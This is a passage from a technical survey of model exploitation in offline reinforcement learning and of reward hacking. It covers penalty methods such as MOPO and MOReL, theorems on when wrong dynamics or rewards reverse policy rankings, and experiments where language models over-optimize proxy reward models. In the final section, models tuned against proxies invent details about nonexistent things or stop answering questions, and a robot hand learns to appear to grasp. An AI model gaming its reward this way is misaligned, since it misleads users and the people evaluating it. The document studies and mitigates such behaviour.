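Rollouts of k steps can't reach states more than k steps from the recorded ones. If a better route passes through 20 steps of unfamiliar states, a program with three-step rollouts can find it only if the value estimate V happens to be high at the edge of that region. A 20-step rollout could cross the region, but the model would have no data on the states along the way.

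## Agents that cannot test their model in the world: ensembles, penalties and repair

A controller that acts in the real environment can learn from its failures, as Atkeson's robot did with the pendulum. A program that learns to dose chemotherapy can't work this way because its failures would harm patients, so it has to learn from records of earlier treatments. Researchers call this *offline* reinforcement learning. It is the hardest setting for a learned model, because the controller's mistakes never produce the data that would correct them.

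In the one-action example, an offline controller never gets a fourth measurement, so it keeps choosing u = 3. Retraining on failures, exploration bonuses, and Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature tuning all need real trials. Without such trials, a designer can either make the controller rely less on its model or look for other information about the model's errors.

### Averaging over many models

Two earlier methods supplied many of the techniques for making controllers cautious, although both still collected new data from the real system. PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, fits a Gaussian process, a form of regression that predicts a distribution over outcomes, with a wider spread where data are scarce. It then seeks the controller with the best average result over that distribution, much as Schneider's cautious planner did. Kurutach and colleagues cite PILCO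 as one of the earlier works that pointed out model bias, their name for model exploitation. They add that Gaussian processes had worked only on tasks with few state variables, and that carrying the uncertainty through to the controller takes a lot of computation.

Kurutach and colleagues wanted the same protection for neural networks. With a single network as the model, they tried holding back some starting states and stopping training when the policy no longer improved on them. This was not enough, because they scored the policy on those states with the same model, which tended to repeat its mistakes.

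Their remedy was an ensemble of networks trained on the same data, differing only in their initial weights and the order of the training examples. At every step of a rollout, the program picks one network at random to predict the next state. An exploit that works in only one of five networks and takes ten steps in a row would then succeed in about one rollout in ten million. After every five updates, the program tests the policy in each network, and it soon stops optimizing if the policy has improved in fewer than 70% of them.

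On six simulated robots, the method matched the best model-free algorithms using about a hundredth of the data. The ensemble doesn't explain all of this result, because Kurutach and colleagues also stopped using the model's derivatives and used the networks only as simulators.

Like Schneider's averaging, the ensemble doesn't stop a controller from choosing an action whose average prediction is too high. The offline methods of 2020 therefore penalize uncertainty.

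### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from MBPO, the method that branches short rollouts from recorded states, and changed the reward. If u(s, a) estimates the model's error for action a in state s, the controller trains on

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where λ sets the price of uncertainty. The controller may still leave the data, but only where the predicted gain exceeds the penalty.

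The guarantee depends on a strong assumption about u, which Yu and colleagues call *admissibility*: for every state and action, u must be at least as large as the distance between the predicted and the real probabilities of the next state. Take total variation as the distance and rewards between 0 and 1. One wrong prediction can then change the expected value of the next state by at most u times the effective horizon h. If λ is γh, the penalty at each step covers the worst harm that the error at that step can do. It follows that:

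1. No policy's penalized return in the model exceeds its actual return.
2. A policy's penalized return falls short of its actual return by at most 2λ times its total discounted uncertainty. One λ is for the penalty, and the other is for the chance that the model underrates the policy.
3. The program picks the policy with the highest penalized return, so that policy's actual return is at least

actual return of π − 2λ · (total uncertainty of π)

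for every other policy π. The policy that collected the data should have little uncertainty along its path, so the learned policy should do about as well or better. But the numbers are as loose as those from the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and an uncertainty of only 0.01 at every step allows a loss of 198 when no return can exceed 100.

Nobody knows how to compute an admissible u for a neural network. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest spread as u. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by hand.

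The original u in MOPO is each network's own estimate of how variable the outcome is, so it also penalizes the controller for chance events such as a coin toss, which no amount of data would make predictable. Later accounts are less clear about what u measures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says methods in the style of MOPO typically measure disagreement between the models, which reflects missing data and not chance.

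The penalty still allowed some generalization, and it was most useful when the task differed from the one in the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated four-legged robot learning to run forward and used them to train a controller to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode would have earned 2,312 points on the new task. MBPO, which has no penalty, earned 14, and MOPO earned 2,531. On a second task, a robot had to learn to jump as well as run from recordings only of running. MOPO earned 4,017 points, against 1,809 for the best recorded episode.

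### Ending the rollout

Also in May 2020, *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a harsher rule. A detector labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. Known pairs behave as the model predicts, while an unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a large negative reward at every step.

With MOPO, a robot can take two uncertain steps to reach a better region, with a penalty for each. In MOReL's model, the first uncertain step ends the simulated run. Yu and colleagues saw the ability to continue as a possible advantage of MOPO, their softer penalty method. The advantage of MOReL's hard rule is that no predicted reward, however large, can let the robot continue past an uncertain step.

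The detector may call a combination known only if it can *guarantee* that the model's error there, in total variation distance, is at most α. If rewards lie between −R and R, and the model has the right starting states and a perfect planner, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

4γh² · R · α + 2h · R · E[γᵀ]

where T is the time at which the best policy first does something unknown. The first term covers errors inside the known region. The second is the price of staying there. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, it is about 73 if the best policy leaves the known region after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it leaves after 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid a loss of roughly this kind in the worst case, since the data may simply lack what the best policy does.

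In practice, they train four networks and call a combination unknown when the largest distance between any two predictions exceeds a threshold. Someone again has to choose the threshold. Agreement among the four networks also doesn't guarantee that any of them is right.

In the 2020 experiments, MOReL had the best average score in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and data set. Kidambi and colleagues also compared it with the same kind of training in an ordinary learned model. Training in the ordinary model worked surprisingly well at first, but on three of the four robots real performance could collapse after a few hundred updates. With MOReL, the return in the pessimistic model followed the actual return closely throughout training and never rose far above it. This is one of the few direct comparisons of predicted and actual returns in this literature, and the result agrees with the theory.

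Both methods also have results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Random behavior scores about 0 on it and an expert about 100. Kidambi and colleagues added their results in a later version of the paper. The second column of the table gives scores for imitating the recorded actions without a model.

| Data | Imitation | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
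| Hopper, random behavior | 1.6 | 4.5 | 11.7 | 53.6 |
| Half-cheetah, half expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, half expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Average of all 12 data sets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beat the version without a penalty on 11 of the 12 data sets. The exception is the hopper with expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7 and copying the recorded behavior would have scored 111.9. The average scores for MOPO and MOReL come from separate papers that average over training differently, so part of the gap between them may be unrelated to how the methods treat uncertainty.

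### When all the models agree

Suppose the controller in the one-action example trains an ensemble of three straight lines, each fitted to two of the three measurements. At u = 3 they predict payoffs of 5.40, 4.80 and 4.28. The spread is only 1.12, but every prediction is more than 7 too high because all three lines lack the −u² term. A thousand straight lines would agree just as closely and still omit that term. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, so an optimizer can still exploit the errors they share.

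If the controller maximizes the average prediction minus λ times the spread, the result depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Chosen action | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Between 4 and 8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Above 8 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

A low penalty weight doesn't stop the exploit, and a high one keeps the controller inside its data. No weight leads the controller to u = 1, but a threshold like MOReL's could if set at a spread of 0.32. With a threshold of 0.8, the controller would choose u = 2.2 and get −0.44, and the three measurements give no reason to prefer one threshold over the other.

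A designer with access to the real system would try several values of λ and keep the best, but an offline designer can't. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes the consequence for MOPO. With well-calibrated uncertainty and the right λ, MOPO should only improve on the recorded behavior, but in practice it often fails to recover expert performance that is present in the data. The hopper result is an example of this failure.

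An overly cautious controller stays near its data and never finds the better behavior that its model could have predicted correctly. This problem is easy to overlook because such a controller rarely fails spectacularly. *RENEW* criticizes pessimism mainly for this, since the reason to train a model is to be able to go beyond the recorded data.

### Values that nothing corrects

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised a different objection, that the penalties may mostly be treating another problem. In the usual procedure, which combines short rollouts with a learned value function, they replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Every prediction was now correct, so all the uncertainty penalties were zero. Training failed completely on most of the tasks, although by the standard account performance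 should have been at its best.

Sims and colleagues' explanation concerns *edge-of-reach* states, which only the last step of a rollout can reach. Suppose the data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, each action moves the agent one position, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout can reach position 13 only by starting at 10 and going right every time. The program uses its estimated value of 13 to compute the value of 12, but no rollout continues from 13, so nothing corrects the estimate for 13.

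The controller steers toward such states when their estimated values are too high. A neural network can amplify the error, because raising the value of one position tends to raise the value of its neighbor. If the network's value for position 13 is always 2% above its value for position 12, and γ is 0.99, each round of updates multiplies both values by about 1.01. After a thousand rounds they have grown about 17,000-fold.

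Sims and colleagues also saw this kind of explosion with learned models. Model errors could explain the value estimates only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million. The rewards that the agent collected in the model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. They conclude that uncertainty penalties help mainly by accident, because they hold down values at the edge of the rollouts. They propose lowering doubtful value estimates directly, and their method keeps working when the model's dynamics are perfect.

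This is strong evidence about one design, short rollouts plus a value function, on one benchmark. Wrong dynamics can still do harm in other designs. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no value function and trained on whole episodes, and it still exploited its model. Even so, the argument makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a penalty that raises a score may have stopped the controller from exploiting the model or stopped the value estimates from exploding, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

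The problem is also worse offline. A robot that still acts in the world would go to position 13, find nothing special there, and record the visit. Later rollouts could then start from 13 and correct its value.

### Asking which rollout looks real

RENEW, from July 2026, tries to repair the model without new data from the environment. Its premise is that people who couldn't demonstrate a task can still see that an object has passed through a wall. A judge sees two imagined transitions and chooses the more realistic one. Asking which one is better instead could reinforce the model's errors. In a maze, for example, a judge might prefer an agent that passes through a wall because it arrives sooner.

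Let ℓ(A) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to transition A. The program assumes that the judge prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

and adjusts the model to make the judge's actual choices as likely as possible. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance to passing through a wall and a 10% chance to bumping into it. The formula then says that the judge will pick the bump as the realistic outcome only 10% of the time. When the judge does pick it, training shifts probability from the first outcome to the second.

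The model already predicts most random transitions well, so asking the judge about them would waste time. RENEW therefore asks more often about states where an ensemble of three models disagrees. In the main test, each model first learned a 10 × 10 maze from 500 recorded transitions and predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 judgments, accuracy rose to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the states were chosen uniformly.

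The choice of questions mattered even more in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. RENEW's questions improved the model, while uniform questions made it worse, apparently because it forgot things it had known. In two small control tasks with continuous states, uniform questions did better when each judgment compared two candidates, but RENEW's did better when each judgment ranked eight, which meant fewer updates.

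A program, not a person, made the judgments in these experiments, by comparing each imagined transition with the true one and picking the closer. Human judges would make mistakes and have trouble with differences less obvious than a missing wall. Judgments are also a poor substitute for data when there is no trained model to start from. A model trained from scratch needed about a million judgments to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

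The paper measures prediction error and uncertainty, but it trains no policy in the repaired model and reports no actual return, so it does not test whether the repair stops exploitation. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so an accuracy of 97.2% can still leave 11 of them wrong, and one wrongly predicted gap in a wall can be enough for a planner to exploit. RENEW also uses disagreement among its three models to find questions, so it does not prioritize errors that all three share.

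### Agents inside large world models

Penalties and early stops are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train controllers for physical robots from recorded data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout at unreliable transitions, as MOReL does, but gives a final reward of zero instead of a large penalty. This deters an agent only if continuing would have earned a positive total reward. If every step gives a negative reward, an agent might look for unreliable transitions to end the rollout.

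Controllers trained inside the largest world models have mostly been kept close to recorded human behavior instead. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play. It practiced inside a world model with two billion parameters and never in the game. It was the first agent trained this way to obtain diamonds, a task that takes people about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It obtained them in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes and made an iron pickaxe, a late step toward diamonds, in 29%.

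The paper's main text describes no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty. Several other choices limit exploitation, though Hafner and colleagues explain only some of them in those terms:

- The agent first learns to imitate the players. While it practices in the model, a penalty keeps its choices close to those of a frozen copy of the imitator.
- Practice rollouts start from recorded situations.
- The model learns its dynamics from ordinary play, while the imitator learns from sequences in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. Hafner and colleagues separate the two "to avoid optimistic generations". A model that saw success too often would learn to predict it too often.
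- The part of the network that predicts the future can't see which task the agent is pursuing. Otherwise it could learn that agents looking for diamonds tend to find them, whatever they do.
- Each update uses only whether a rollout went better or worse than expected, not by how much. Hafner and colleagues chose this to balance tasks with different rewards, but it also means that one wildly overrated rollout counts no more than a slightly overrated one.

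Practice inside Dreamer 4's model improved on imitation at every milestone tested, and by more at the harder ones, so the agent's gains inside the model carried over to the game at least in part. The main text doesn't give success rates inside the model, so we can't tell how much of the gain was lost in the real game. A human player could complete 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, compared with 5 inside the best earlier model, which tended to finish buildings that the player had only begun. But Dreamer 4's model has a memory of less than ten seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

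*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does compare the two worlds for robots that handle objects. Video models for robots usually learn from human demonstrations, nearly all of which succeed. As a result, their most common error is an optimistic one that Yin and colleagues call hallucinated success. For example, the gripper misses a carrot, but the model predicts that the carrot moves with it anyway. Yin and colleagues let a robot play with objects on its own for a total of 30 hours, so that the training data also included missed grasps, slips and collisions.

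They then ran each of 18 policies 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the video model. The real and predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.877, higher than with models trained on human data. This is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as high if the model overrated every policy by the same amount. The policies had also learned from demonstrations and never trained in the model, so they had no chance to learn to exploit its errors.

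Yin and colleagues also ran that harder test, using reinforcement learning inside the video model to improve policies. Real success rates rose by up to 65%. They froze the original policy and trained only a small network that chooses the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. This probably restricts the search much as Dreamer 4's imitator does. But in the model trained on demonstrations, policies learned to exploit misjudged failures, and real success rates could fall.

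Yin and colleagues' observations about exploitation are more mixed than the theory suggests. In several runs with the weaker models, the policy learned actions that earned high rewards in the model but made no sense in reality, yet it often still worked well on the robot. They suspect that these actions belonged to imagined situations that never came up in reality. With longer training, however, some policies kept improving in the model while their real success declined, especially when they returned repeatedly to a narrow set of imagined states. The researchers give no pair of figures for this decline.

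*HaWMPO* (September 2026) addresses the same problem with a separate network that scores how far each imagined rollout can be trusted, and it uses the score when training the policy. The score resembles MOPO's penalty but applies to a whole imagined video instead of a single prediction. The scoring network is also learned, so a policy could in principle find rollouts that are wrong but still score as reliable.

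Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the policy close to the original one, or stopping when success on the real robot begins to fall. The second method is more direct, but it requires real trials, which a strictly offline agent can't run.

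## Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards compared

Yin and colleagues' video model predicts the results of a robot's actions. Other learned models score how good a result is, and an optimizer can exploit those too. *Reward hacking* is optimization against a flawed reward that raises the measured reward while lowering the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The game's physics worked as usual, but the way it awarded points was flawed.

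### Two definitions with the same form

Skalse and colleagues compare the true reward with a proxy, the reward that the optimizer actually uses. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R. Two rewards R and R′ are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π)

The environment is the same in both comparisons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward the same and compares two sets of transition probabilities, T and T′. They are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies if it contains π and π′ such that

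J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If R or T is the truth, an optimizer that moves from π to π′ raises its score and makes the real result worse.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can drive slowly and deliver one parcel per step, or drive fast and deliver two. Fast driving can drain the battery. A robot with an empty battery delivers nothing until someone recharges it. The learned model underestimates how quickly fast driving drains the battery:

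| Current state | Real chance of being charged at the next step | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charged, driving slowly | 1 | 1 |
| Charged, driving fast | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Empty | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let V and E be the returns when starting with a charged and an empty battery. Then E = 0.9 · (0.1V + 0.9E), which gives E = 0.474V. For a robot that always drives fast, V = 2 + 0.9 · (0.5V + 0.5E), so the real return from a charged battery is 5.94. With the model's probabilities, the return is 13.57.

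| Policy | Real return | Return with the wrong transition table | Return with a wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always fast | 5.94 | 13.57 | 13.57 |

The last column uses the real transition table and a reward that counts each fast step as 4.57 parcels instead of 2. The extra 2.57 is the value the model's error adds. The model overstates the chance of staying charged by 0.4, and in the model a charged battery is worth 7.14 more than an empty one. With a discount of 0.9 for the one-step delay, this adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 7.14 = 2.57.

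The returns alone therefore can't show which kind of error the designer made. But the two errors give matching returns only for these two policies. If the robot chooses its speed by a coin toss at every step, its predicted return is 12.1 with the wrong table and 12.8 with the wrong reward.

### From dynamics to rewards, but not back

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever wrong dynamics reverse the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward reverses the same ranking in the real environment. In the proof, this reward for each state and action is the discounted number of times the wrongly preferred policy visits that pair, minus the same count for the better policy. For the delivery robot, this gives a reward of 3.0 for a fast step, 7.0 for a step with an empty battery and −10 for a slow step.

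Fast driving ranks first under this reward, but mainly because a fast robot spends so much time with an empty battery. The reward therefore preserves the reversed order of one pair of policies, but not the reason for the reversal or the ranking of other policies.

A wrong reward can cause mistakes that wrong dynamics cannot. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each press of a red button, and the proxy reward is 1 for each press of a blue one. The proxy reverses the ranking of "always red" and "always blue". No error about the dynamics can do this, because under the true reward always pressing red earns 1 per step and always pressing blue earns 0, whatever states the buttons lead to.

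### Why reversals are hard to avoid

The simplest argument uses policies that choose at random, once at the start, which of two other policies to follow. Suppose the model correctly ranks A as the best policy and C as the worst. The return of a third policy, B, is really 30% of the way from C's to A's, but the model puts it at 60%. Now consider a policy that follows A with probability 0.45 and C otherwise. Its return is 45% of the way from C's to A's both in reality and in the model, so it is really better than B, but the model ranks it lower. Skalse and colleagues used this argument for rewards, and it works for dynamics too.

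Most controllers choose each action with a probability that depends only on the current state, rather than tossing a coin at the start. For these controllers, the main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open region*, meaning some policy together with every policy whose probabilities are only slightly different. On such a set, two dynamics models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of the models is trivial (gives every policy the same return). The theorem covers the set of all such policies, the set of those within any fixed margin of the best, and the set of those that are nearly deterministic.

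Skalse and colleagues had proved the same for rewards, but their proof does not carry over. A policy's return is the sum of each reward times the discounted number of visits, so it changes in a straight line as the reward changes. Changing the dynamics changes the visit counts themselves, and the relationship becomes nonlinear. The new proof looks at how the return depends on the policy instead:

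1. The return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. If the delivery robot drives fast with probability θ, its real return is (1 + θ)/(0.1 + 0.237θ), and its predicted return is (1 + θ)/(0.1 + 0.047θ).
2. At any policy, compare the direction in which the real return rises fastest with the direction in which the predicted return does. If they differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A small step each way along that change gives a reversed pair.
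3. If the directions agree throughout the open region, they agree for all policies that give every action some probability, because ratios of polynomials can't match on a small region and then diverge.
4. One can move between any two of these policies with the same real return without changing that return on the way. Since the directions agree, the predicted return stays constant too. It therefore depends only on the real return and rises with it, so the two rankings are identical.

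As θ increases, the delivery robot's real return falls and its predicted return rises, so any two values of θ give a reversed pair. The proof doesn't depend on why the two returns differ, so it also yields the older result about rewards.

### Choosing from a finite list

Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards differ when the optimizer may choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the order of two policies, although it treats some unequal ones as equal. If the proxy counts only the attic, it reverses some policies by ranking cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

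They prove that every finite list of policies has a safe proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true one. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops at the first tie between policies, because two policies must tie before they can swap places. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they did, the first tie would make all the policies equal. Even a safe proxy can be a poor guide. For example, if the proxy counts only two rooms, a cleaning robot may leave the kitchen dirty.

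The paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee that a safe but different dynamics model exists. In its counterexample, one policy earns a reward in both of two states, another in only one, and the third in neither. Every possible dynamics model ranks them in that order, so no model gives a different ranking and the guarantee fails. But a controller can't exploit the model's errors here, since even a completely wrong model ranks the policies correctly. It is still unknown which conditions would give a guarantee for finite lists of policies.

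### A reversed pair may never matter

In the coin-toss argument, a planner that follows the model's ranking picks A, which really is the best policy. The model is still exploitable, because it misranks two other policies that the planner would never choose. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that an optimizer will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. The same paper's tolerance ε addresses only the size of the loss.

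Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues solving climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practical concerns. Hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, but the best policy according to the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The delivery robot meets this definition if it used to drive slowly, since its return falls from 10 to 5.94, but the coin-toss example doesn't. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that its repaired reward can't lead to a policy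 worse than the reference.

### Measuring the damage in language models

Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model.

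As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. One of their methods was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

d · (α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues found the formula using n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000.

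The selection effect alone can't explain the fall. If independent, normally distributed noise makes up half the variance of the proxy score, half of every predicted gain is real, and the gold score should keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn to give longer answers higher scores and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping, much as the straight line kept rising past u = 1.

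Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined what the optimizer finds. They trained small models from two open families, Qwen and Llama, against proxies built from the same families. Both proxies predicted 79.8% of held-out preferences correctly. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models, and judges from another family agreed with it on 85% to 86% of test pairs. To measure the false part of the improvement, they used

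1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in proxy score)

The table gives this share after 600 training steps. It also gives the results of two tests, one with ordinary factual questions and one with questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Language model | Proxy | False share of the gain | Factual questions left unanswered, before and after | Details invented about nonexistent things, before and after |
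|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10%, 10% | 83%, 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 21%, 10% | 95%, 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 10%, 67% | 83%, 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 21%, 98% | 95%, 30% |

Two equally accurate proxies therefore led to opposite behavior. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama proxy gave them to answers that explained how to look something up. The models invented details only modestly more often, since they already did so most of the time. The change in unanswered questions was much larger.

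The models didn't learn to exploit every error in the proxies. Both proxies gave an answer about the same score whether or not it adopted a user's wrong suggestion, while the gold score was much lower for answers that did. The models kept following wrong suggestions about as often as before, presumably because doing it more wouldn't have raised their proxy scores. An optimizer moves toward an error only if that raises the proxy score, so a list of a proxy's errors doesn't show which ones the optimizer will exploit.

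In these experiments, the gold score leveled off, falling by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues credit a penalty on moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues left this penalty out of most of their experiments. In the Qwen–Qwen pair, the trained model's answers still beat the original's in 66.6% of judged comparisons. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, this trained model isn't hacking its reward, even though 41% of its measured improvement was false.

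### What can contradict the proxy

If the delivery robot acts on the wrong transition table, the error soon shows in how often its battery runs out. The model gives only about a 0.2% chance that the battery will run out on five or more of ten fast steps, but in reality it runs out on five of them on average. If the robot has the wrong reward instead, the battery runs out as often as predicted, and the robot receives exactly the 4.57 points per fast step that it expected. Its records match its predictions, so someone has to compare the points with the number of parcels to find the error.

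With a language model, that comparison means asking people to judge new answers, and their judgments can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Their experiment can't reproduce this problem because its gold model defines the correct answer. Real reward models can therefore have errors that such experiments don't measure.

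Whether real experience can correct a learned model doesn't depend only on whether the model predicts dynamics or rewards. Schmidhuber's 1990 controller had a learned model of pain, which real pain signals corrected at every step. An offline controller can't test its dynamics model. *RENEW* compensates for this with preferences, a kind of feedback more commonly used with reward models.

### Which remedies carry over

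Retraining works for reward models too, because the optimized model outputs answers that the reward model overrates, and a judge can then correct their scores. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining with a gold model as the judge. In the first round, strong optimization pushed the gold score below zero. By the fourth, the score stayed positive at similar distances from the original model. Pooling the data from all rounds, as Ross and Bagnell's method does for dynamics, worked best. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained.

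They also found that a language model that had over-optimized once was hard to repair, so it was safest to restart each round from the original model. The main added difficulty compared with learning dynamics is getting labels. A robot observes its next state whenever it acts, but a language model's new answer doesn't come with a score from a trustworthy judge.

Judging a small share of answers during training can help. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random sample and subtracted a penalty from answers that the proxy had overrated. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate from 66.6% to 71.4%. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%.

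Exploration needs more adaptation, because writing an unusual answer reveals nothing about its quality unless someone judges it, whereas Sutton's agent can find out whether a wall is still there by pushing against it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyzes a simplified case in which every answer has an independent true reward. In that case, an answer that nobody has compared with another can't contribute to the expected improvement. The independence assumption is too strict, since real reward models generalize between similar answers, but exploration still has to include choosing which answers to have judged.

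Uncertainty penalties are easy to transfer from dynamics models to reward models, but they have the same weakness there, since several reward models can share an error. Wang and colleagues used two proxies, one from each family, and gave each answer the lower of their two scores. The win rate fell to 61.4%, below the result with a single proxy. Neither proxy could verify facts, so taking the lower score couldn't add that ability. The result comes from one pairing and two training runs, and Wolf and colleagues got better results from a similar rule with larger reward models.

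Disagreement was more useful for deciding which answers to check. When Wang and colleagues consulted the gold models wherever the Qwen proxy's score exceeded the Llama proxy's by a fixed amount, the win rate rose to 73.1%. Weak evidence suggested that the language model had begun to produce answers that fell just below the threshold for a check, but the difference from random checks could be due to chance.

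Limiting the amount of optimization is the remedy that transfers most directly between the two problems, because it doesn't require knowing where the errors are. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on distance from the original model worked like stopping early. It held back the decline in the gold score but didn't improve the best score available at a given distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids a decline in the true reward.

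How far it is worth optimizing depends on the data. In their simplified case, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this ceiling, and with an imperfect proxy it may do harm. The ceiling rises slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In experiments over that range, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, though log M itself fit nearly as well for the smallest proxies. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in dynamics, where the best planning horizon grew with the data.

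Limits of this kind do not guarantee a good policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough test error in the reward model rules out a large loss of true reward. But for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model that accurate can still lead to a bad policy. They also show that similar problems persist when training penalizes distance from a reference policy.

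A shorter planning horizon helps only against errors in the dynamics. If only the immediate reward counts, the next state doesn't matter, and policies rank the same under every dynamics model. But a wrong reward can still mislead the controller on the first step.
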